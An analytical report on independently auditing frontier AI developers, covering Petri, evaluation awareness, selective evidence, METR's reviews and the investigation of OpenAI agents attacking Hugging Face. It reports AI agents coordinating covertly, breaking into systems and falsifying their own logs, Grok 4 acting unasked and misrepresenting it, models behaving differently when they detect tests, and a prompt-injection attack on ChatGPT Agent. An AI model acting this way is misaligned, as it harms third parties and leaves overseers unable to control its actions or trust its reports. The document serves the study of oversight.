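A single score can hide a wide range of plausible values. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the model had nearly exhausted the test, which contained few very long tasks. If a safety framework set its threshold at ten hours, an auditor could not tell whether the model had crossed it. She would need new, longer tasks, because repeating the same ones would help little.

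The measurements of how long tasks take people add more uncertainty. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the normal variation between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Auditors can therefore be more confident in the trend than in any one model's time horizon.

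Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

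### Automated auditors

Benchmarks can't cover situations nobody has thought of, and people are too slow to try thousands by hand. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of this work. The auditor writes a short "seed instruction", such as a scenario in which an AI agent finds evidence of fraud. One language model plays the users and simulates the tools, the audited model responds over many turns, and a third model scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other traits. An auditor can test an idea with only minutes of work.

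Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seed instructions and two auditor models to produce 362 transcripts for each model under test. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall, while Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many scenarios are likely to elicit misbehavior.

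Anthropic's model scored near the top of a test Anthropic designed. Using rival companies' models as judges protects against biased scoring but not against a biased choice of scenarios. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. Anyone with API access can run Petri, and it is a major part of AISI's testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes more than 170 ready-made seeds. Since developers can read these too, an outside auditor should add private seeds of her own.

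### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is common and can distort the results of all these methods. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that researchers tested leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found them good at telling tests from real conversations.

Petri's developers divide the clues that a model is being tested into two kinds. Some come from careless design, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that returns contradictory results, and testers can remove them. Others are part of the test. A model that suddenly receives secret files and unusual powers may become suspicious, but testers have to provide them to see what the model does with them.

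For version 2.0, the developers rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor model revise unrealistic messages before sending them. Together, these changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. This figure counts only cases where the model stated its suspicion, and Anthropic had no concrete evidence about unstated awareness. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which an auditor could mistake for better behaviour, apparently because the temptations had become too subtle for the models to notice.

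Petri 3.0 has an add-on that runs tests with the same standing instructions and scaffold as real customers' sessions. This removes more clues that the model is being tested, but an outside auditor can use the add-on fully only if the company shares its instructions and scaffold.

Interpretability tools can look for signs of test awareness that a model doesn't express. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem found patterns of internal activity linked to this awareness and used them to steer models towards or away from it. Apollo Research reports that when Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into text, 16% of the translations showed signs of evaluation awareness that the model had never put into words. When Anthropic suppressed the signals linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour increased, so the earlier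 tests had made those models look somewhat safer than they were.

Such tools can be wrong, and suppressing one signal may disturb others, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that awareness was the cause.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it's being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, told Krywko that having people review random real interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. These points are compatible because records of real use can show whether a test result holds outside the test, while invented scenarios can reveal dangers that haven't yet arisen.

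### Models that adapt to the user

A model may also respond to who is asking. In August 2026, Transluce published a study in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the same tasks from different apparent users. They worked mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can place the user's email address in the model's context. They added a short note of the user's name and job. The 280 identities came in four groups of 70:

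- well-known people in AI, with a focus on safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities outside AI
- invented members of the US public, as a baseline

Claude completed four tasks, with about 100 items per task for each user identity. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard questions, graded other answers and responded to borderline harmful requests. Its responses should not depend on the user's name in any of these tasks.

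For the well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve hard questions. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The shifts were in the same direction but smaller for the invented colleagues, so an employer's name alone had some effect.

The effects were much larger than average for a few people. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points. The share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 percentage points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers stress that this reflects on the model, not on her, and that it was almost certainly an accident of training.

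They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the confidence of 22 models, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. Older models often mentioned the user in their written reasoning (64% of the time for GLM-4.6), but the latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time. The people with the largest effects also varied by model. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Askell ranked only 45th.

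The study measured predictions, grades and replies to fixed prompts, so it doesn't show that a model would behave dangerously for some users. In early trials, the effect did not appear on several tasks with clear-cut answers. Still, the company's own staff and auditors who log in from a well-known safety organisation may see more cautious behaviour than customers do. An outsider can run part of the test from an ordinary account and compare the results.

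Auditors using anonymous accounts would miss any special treatment of powerful people, so some tests need realistic identities. In the grading task, telling Claude to be more objective narrowed the gap, and three of four detailed marking guides closed it, but the longest didn't.

### A different model in deployment

The version an auditor tests may not be the one customers use. McFadyen and colleagues report that AISI examined two pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and that the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. An audit of only the older version would have been out of date before publication.

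Even an unchanged model can behave differently inside another product. *Safety Under Scaffolding* describes a scaffold that moved two models' sycophancy scores in opposite directions, 35.6 percentage points apart, on identical questions. An auditor therefore can't apply one general correction for the scaffold. She has to repeat at least some tests in each important product, but a company with hundreds of business customers may not know every scaffold those customers use.

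### Evidence that the company selects

Companies can also mislead an auditor with genuine results by sharing only the best ones. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail in 5% of attacks, and the company runs ten batches of 50 attacks. Each batch has an 8% chance of containing no failures (0.95^50), so the company has about a 55% chance of getting at least one perfect batch to show the auditor.

Companies can also tune a product to a known test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite a 1990s dispute over whether Sun Microsystems had manipulated CaffeineMark, a software speed test.

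An auditor can make selective reporting harder by agreeing on the test plan with the company before anyone sees results, asking for a list of every run, including abandoned ones, and choosing at random which transcripts to read. She can also repeat a few of the company's tests. But these steps don't reveal runs that the company left off the list.

Redactions can also leave readers with only part of the evidence. In its study of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

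## Examining the company's records, staff and incidents

Testing a model can't show how staff use it before release, how secure the company's servers are, or whether anyone follows the safety framework when a launch is running late. To find out, an auditor has to read documents and logs and talk to people.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much AI safety depends on a company's own monitoring. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had broken in until about a week afterwards, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An auditor could have used a benchmark to measure how good the agents were at hacking, but not to find out that the company's monitoring would miss them.

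### Compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a developer keeps the promises in its safety framework. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the promises would reduce the risk enough. A developer that promises very little could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review. By May 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, and Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

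Many company promises are too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues quote a line from Anthropic's framework that says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. The company would keep this promise whether or not it consulted anyone. They suggest naming the conditions under which the company must consult outside experts.

A reviewer can grade vague promises as written, which takes little work but leaves a lot to her interpretation. The most thorough option Homewood and colleagues describe is to turn each promise into objectives and "controls", specific measures that either exist or don't. One objective might be that the safety case (the company's argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough) stays accurate after release. The controls could include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of the threats and a meeting after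 every release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls.

Controls are easier to check than objectives, but the company or a firm it hires would normally design them. For example, a required meeting could take place after every release without anyone rereading the safety case. A reviewer should therefore also ask whether the controls would achieve their objective if staff followed them.

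The evidence comes from four kinds of source, which Homewood and colleagues rank roughly from the least to the most sensitive.

| Source | Examples | What the reviewer can learn | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, public reports | Who is supposed to decide | Whether they did |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails, request tickets | Whether a process exists and left a trail | Unwritten habits |
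| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, watching staff carry out a task from start to finish | How people work day to day | Whatever staff hide from her |
| Technical | System logs, monitoring tools, test results, the models | Whether the safeguards work as described | Why people made the decisions they did |

No existing type of firm is well suited to all of this. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for compliance work and for handling secrets, but low for knowledge of AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR know frontier models well but as of 2025 had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues, at least one of whom works for METR, favour combining the two.

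In its "minimalist" version of a review, an accounting firm would read the structural sources. The company would announce only that a review had taken place, and would not delay any launch to wait for the result. In the "comprehensive" version, a Big Four firm and outside experts would use all four kinds of source every 12 months. The company would publish a summary and delay certain actions until it complied in key areas.

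### Tracing a decision to its sign-off

Suppose the chatbot company promises that nobody will use a new model, even internally, until the head of safety has seen the results of its cyberattack tests and approved its safeguards. The auditor first requests the framework in force at the time, the test plan, the results, the approval and a list of every model the company trained that year. She asks for the versions that existed on the day of the decision, because staff may have edited them since.

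Next the auditor samples the logs. Suppose the company claims that staff review every monitoring alert within 24 hours, and there were 40,000 alerts last year. If staff were late with 5% of them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one late review about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). She has to draw the sample herself. She also needs a sample of ordinary activity, since the alerts don't include anything the monitoring missed.

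To find models the company left off its list, the auditor can start with a record the safety team doesn't control, such as the bills for computing power, and look for large training runs that don't match any listed model.

Then she follows one decision from the evidence to the signature. For a model released in March, she might find these records:

| Date | Record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Access log | 600 employees can use the model |
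| March 4 | Test results | The model exceeds the company's threshold for cyberattacks |
| March 6 | Email | The head of safety approves the safeguards |
| March 9 | Public announcement | Customers get the model |

The company kept the promise in its public launch, but internal use seems to have begun four days too early. An auditor who saw only the email and the announcement would have concluded that the company complied.

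Before reporting a violation, an auditor has to try to reconcile the records with what staff tell her. An engineer might say that only a handful of people tried the model before March 6 and that the system had opened the other accounts automatically. She may be able to check this against usage records. An automatic log usually deserves more weight than a summary someone wrote weeks later, although logs can also be wrong. If she can't resolve the contradiction, she should report it instead of adopting the company's version.

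### Interviews and confidentiality

Staff can explain what the records leave out, but they have reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation, a belief that speaking up will change nothing, confidentiality agreements, and pay that rises with the company's value. Companies also have a legal reason for silence, because a record showing that they knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone sue them. Still, employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they never mentioned to senior management.

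Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews with credible anonymity, protection for whistleblowers, and clear instructions from management about what staff may share. It would also help if the auditor chose whom to interview, including junior staff and people who have left. The auditor will probably learn more by asking "What happened on March 2?" than by asking whether the team follows the framework.

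The company takes a risk too. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. To reduce the risk, a company can have the reviewer work in a secure room and can record every file she opens. Evaluators can also take precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the organisation sorts information into six levels. Only the researchers directly involved learn about unreleased models, and they refer to the models by codename.

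### METR's pilot at four companies

METR had done some work of this kind before 2026. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR followed up on the arguments by gathering more evidence in writing and in conversation, and both organisations revised their documents as a result.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. That depends on a company's monitoring and security as much as on its models, so METR assessed the companies and didn't tie the work to any product launch.

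Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote a public report after the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them hard to shut down.

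The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without telling readers.

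Before approving the release of its information, a company could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it also means readers can't know whether another company joined, disliked what METR was finding and left.

METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and it said this had influenced both the silent exit and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist a redaction. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment.

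Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but if an evaluator holds unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones, the report will lean in the company's favour. METR stood by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the summary thought the disclosure might be the most important part, because it showed that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

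### METR's payment and redaction terms

METR gets most of its funding from donations, which it won't accept from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts only free computing credit from AI companies, and uses large amounts of it for assessments and its own research. Free credit can't pay salaries, so it is less of a temptation than a fee. Still, an evaluator that fell out with a company would have to find money to replace the credit or do fewer tests.

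Redaction terms have varied between reviews. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from a single internal report, under an agreement that predated Anthropic's promises about independent evaluators, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. The terms were better two weeks later for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied METR's study of research speed at the company.

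| Work | What the company could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February–March 2026 | Redact its own non-public information; leave silently | No unmentioned redaction was important to the conclusions |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information except the outline of the scope and terms | No unmentioned redaction was important to the conclusions |
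| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's research automation section, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | The review describes every redaction that was important to the conclusions |

A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the writers know it exists. Only the company and METR can say whether it affected the October review.

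### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face after coordinating on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the conditions of that investigation in unusual detail, making it a useful case for anyone planning an audit.

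Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
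2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark they were working on contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

#### Checking whether the evidence was complete

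OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more. The investigators received a full copy of the message board late on the final day.

On their second visit, the investigators used the message board to check the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI found six with a more detailed search, and its own larger test suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

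The investigators reported this gap as a limitation, and OpenAI invited them back to analyse about 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search similar to one they had proposed. They already had some of these, and the new ones brought their total to about 1,300. When they repeated the test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent that had probably written them. Because many transcripts had missing sections, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

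The fuller evidence changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Auditors of AI agents may therefore need to ask whether the system could have altered its own logs.

#### Using AI to read the evidence

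Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, or about 65 working years to read all 1,300 if each were that long. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and checked what they could by hand.

These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, the summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

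GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also thought a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the hope of using AI to counter a rogue AI "came up short" in the investigation. I think this goes too far, because without AI the investigators couldn't have covered this much evidence in six days. But they lacked a good way to check the AI's work. Future investigators could give the same transcripts to another company's model and compare the answers. They could also include a few transcripts whose contents they already know, to measure how much the AI misses.

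#### What OpenAI kept out

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, although almost all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and further break-ins into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a recurrence.

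OpenAI used its right to redact. The private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Where they could, the two sides agreed on wording to tell readers that something was missing.

The company also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admitted worrying that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They wrote that this worry influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

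#### Objections and replies

The investigators also announced their findings on the forum LessWrong, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, where readers debated whether the work was really independent. One critic thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and objected that a model involved in the attack had analysed the evidence. Another argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and refuse to invite the same people again. This critic praised the investigators' work but said OpenAI was getting the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. They wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that a law might have to require it.

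A third critic pointed out that the agents seemed to have started planning before the period the investigators could examine. The critic thought the investigators should have asked for the earlier records and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

Defenders replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when the evidence proved inadequate, and that the report made clear it did not cover root causes. Another reader thought the report was limited but much better than having only the company's own account. The findings were also used outside the company when METR's president gave a Senate subcommittee evidence about the attack five weeks after the report appeared (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

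The critics are right about the terms. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions and controlled the evidence, so the report is not good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards now work. Withdrawing would have been a mistake, though, because the public would have lost the 91-page report and learned little more about the earlier events. Publishing the limits alongside the findings was a reasonable compromise for a first investigation of this kind, but it would be a poor precedent if companies came to treat the same limits as normal.

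#### What a full investigation would require

On July 28, the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would establish what happened, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which parts of training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's remedies would address the cause.

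| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, many with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
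| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes | None, for the same reason |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, plus time to write |

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Giving outsiders the same access as staff would not have met METR's first requirement. The company would have had to restore the model under controlled conditions for both groups.

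## Comparing outside findings with in-house findings

The investigation at OpenAI showed what three outsiders could establish in six days, but not whether OpenAI's own staff had found more, because the investigators had agreed not to assess the internal investigation. Most evidence on outside auditing has the same gap. The published evidence is less direct than a like-for-like comparison, in which an inside team and an outside team would answer the same question about the same model without seeing each other's work.

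### Who reports on social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of what each side publishes. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mainly peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. Of the later sources, 231 report tests of another organisation's model. The researchers scored how fully each source reported on seven topics: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention ("we check for bias"), 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

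Outside evaluations averaged 2.64 and company reports 0.77. The gap remained on six topics after the researchers adjusted for the year, the type of developer and whether the model's weights were public. On the seventh, the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, they found no outside results.

| Topic | Release reports with no evaluation | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
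| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

The averages exaggerate the difference. A company received a zero for every topic its release report left out, but a paper on bias wasn't marked down for ignoring carbon emissions. The study's figures imply that release reports scored about 1.7 on the topics they covered, so those zeros account for roughly half the gap. The researchers also kept only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search, which favours outsiders who explain their methods.

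The scores measure reporting rather than testing, so a company that tested its model thoroughly but published nothing would get a zero. The researchers' ten interviews with developers suggest that some results went unreported because nobody ran the evaluations. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another said that companies reported nothing about the environment because it had become "a touchy subject".

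Companies' environmental reporting has declined sharply. The average score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Scores for reporting on bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 the next quarter. Some of these quarters include only a few models, but the researchers saw similar declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests well for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

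Outsiders have published more about harms that anyone can see in a model's outputs than about electricity use or moderators' pay. Only the company and its suppliers have the facts about those, so outsiders can't fill the gaps.

### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

An outsider who reviews an in-house report at least addresses the same question as the staff who wrote it. In 2025, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and concluded that the risk was very low. The argument relied on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

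METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's judgement on all nine routes. METR accepts the first claim and mostly accepts the other two. Its main objection is that Opus 4 might act on a bad goal by something like instinct, without ever writing about the goal in its reasoning. The model might also recognise tests without mentioning them in its reasoning, which would make its good behaviour in them weaker evidence. METR thinks this is unlikely in such a limited model.

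METR's most useful contribution came from questioning one of Anthropic's answers. It had given Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to hide its thinking, so the answer directly affected the second claim. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR didn't need the model's weights to uncover this mistake, but it relied on Anthropic's staff to check their own answer.

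METR also saw the unredacted report, samples from the company's alignment tests and evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's abilities. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues.

The review was still far from a blind comparison. An internal team at Anthropic was reviewing the same report, and METR received that team's draft. METR wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview when it published. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model. METR acknowledged that a developer that wanted to game the process could have.

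### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

In 2026, METR and Anthropic disagreed more clearly about how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

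Anthropic published its next risk report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident in that rating because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

The public and private versions of the August report differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate,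 but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

#### METR's own estimate

METR's study of research speed, published in November, took 11 weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main calculation, which used Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks, gave a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

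Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

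An outsider with only public models could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone fit a single jump and an otherwise steady pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out that reading. He also notes that Anthropic had itself published an estimate of about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

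METR's and Anthropic's numbers were therefore close. METR's main contribution was to tell the public about a possibility that Anthropic had acknowledged only in private, which it could do because it had seen both versions of the August report. METR's measurement was less independent than its judgement because Anthropic supplied the internal scores, and an error in those scores could have misled both teams.

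#### Anthropic's position

In its October statement on evaluators, Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work and wanted outsiders with deep access to share evidence and reasoned conclusions instead. The public received the conclusions of METR's redacted study but much less of the evidence. For example, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

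Anthropic also had to apply a threshold from its safety framework, which defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as at least double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The threshold is met if the company either observes this pace or expects it. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's study as showing that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version. On November 10, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

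The amendment came five days after METR's study, but the study may not have caused it. The company had already described the threshold as close.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each company gave the other API access with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results together in August.

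Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse, including requests for help with drugs and terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training. On factual questions designed to provoke errors, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so they gave few false answers but were less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more wrong answers.

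Few outsiders could match a competitor's skill. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI train similar models, know how tests can go wrong and have plenty of computing power. But each company sells a rival product and chose which tests to run. It may also have used the same tests while developing its own models, which would give those models an advantage. So Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is more convincing than a result that favored Claude would have been.

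Competitors can also be too lenient. Each company knew the other was about to publish findings about its models, so both had a reason to be polite. Commercial disputes can interfere as well. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer over an alleged breach of its terms, although it said safety testing could continue.

The exercise compared models more than it compared auditors. If each company had first sealed its findings on its own models, readers could have seen what the rival's audit added.

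### Government testers and ChatGPT Agent

A government institute can have some of a competitor's skill without having a product to sell. In July 2025, OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI later found two security flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. An attacker could combine them with text that hijacks an AI agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. The attacker could then control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

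OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said the UK AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. For that work, the institute had received prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models that rarely refused.

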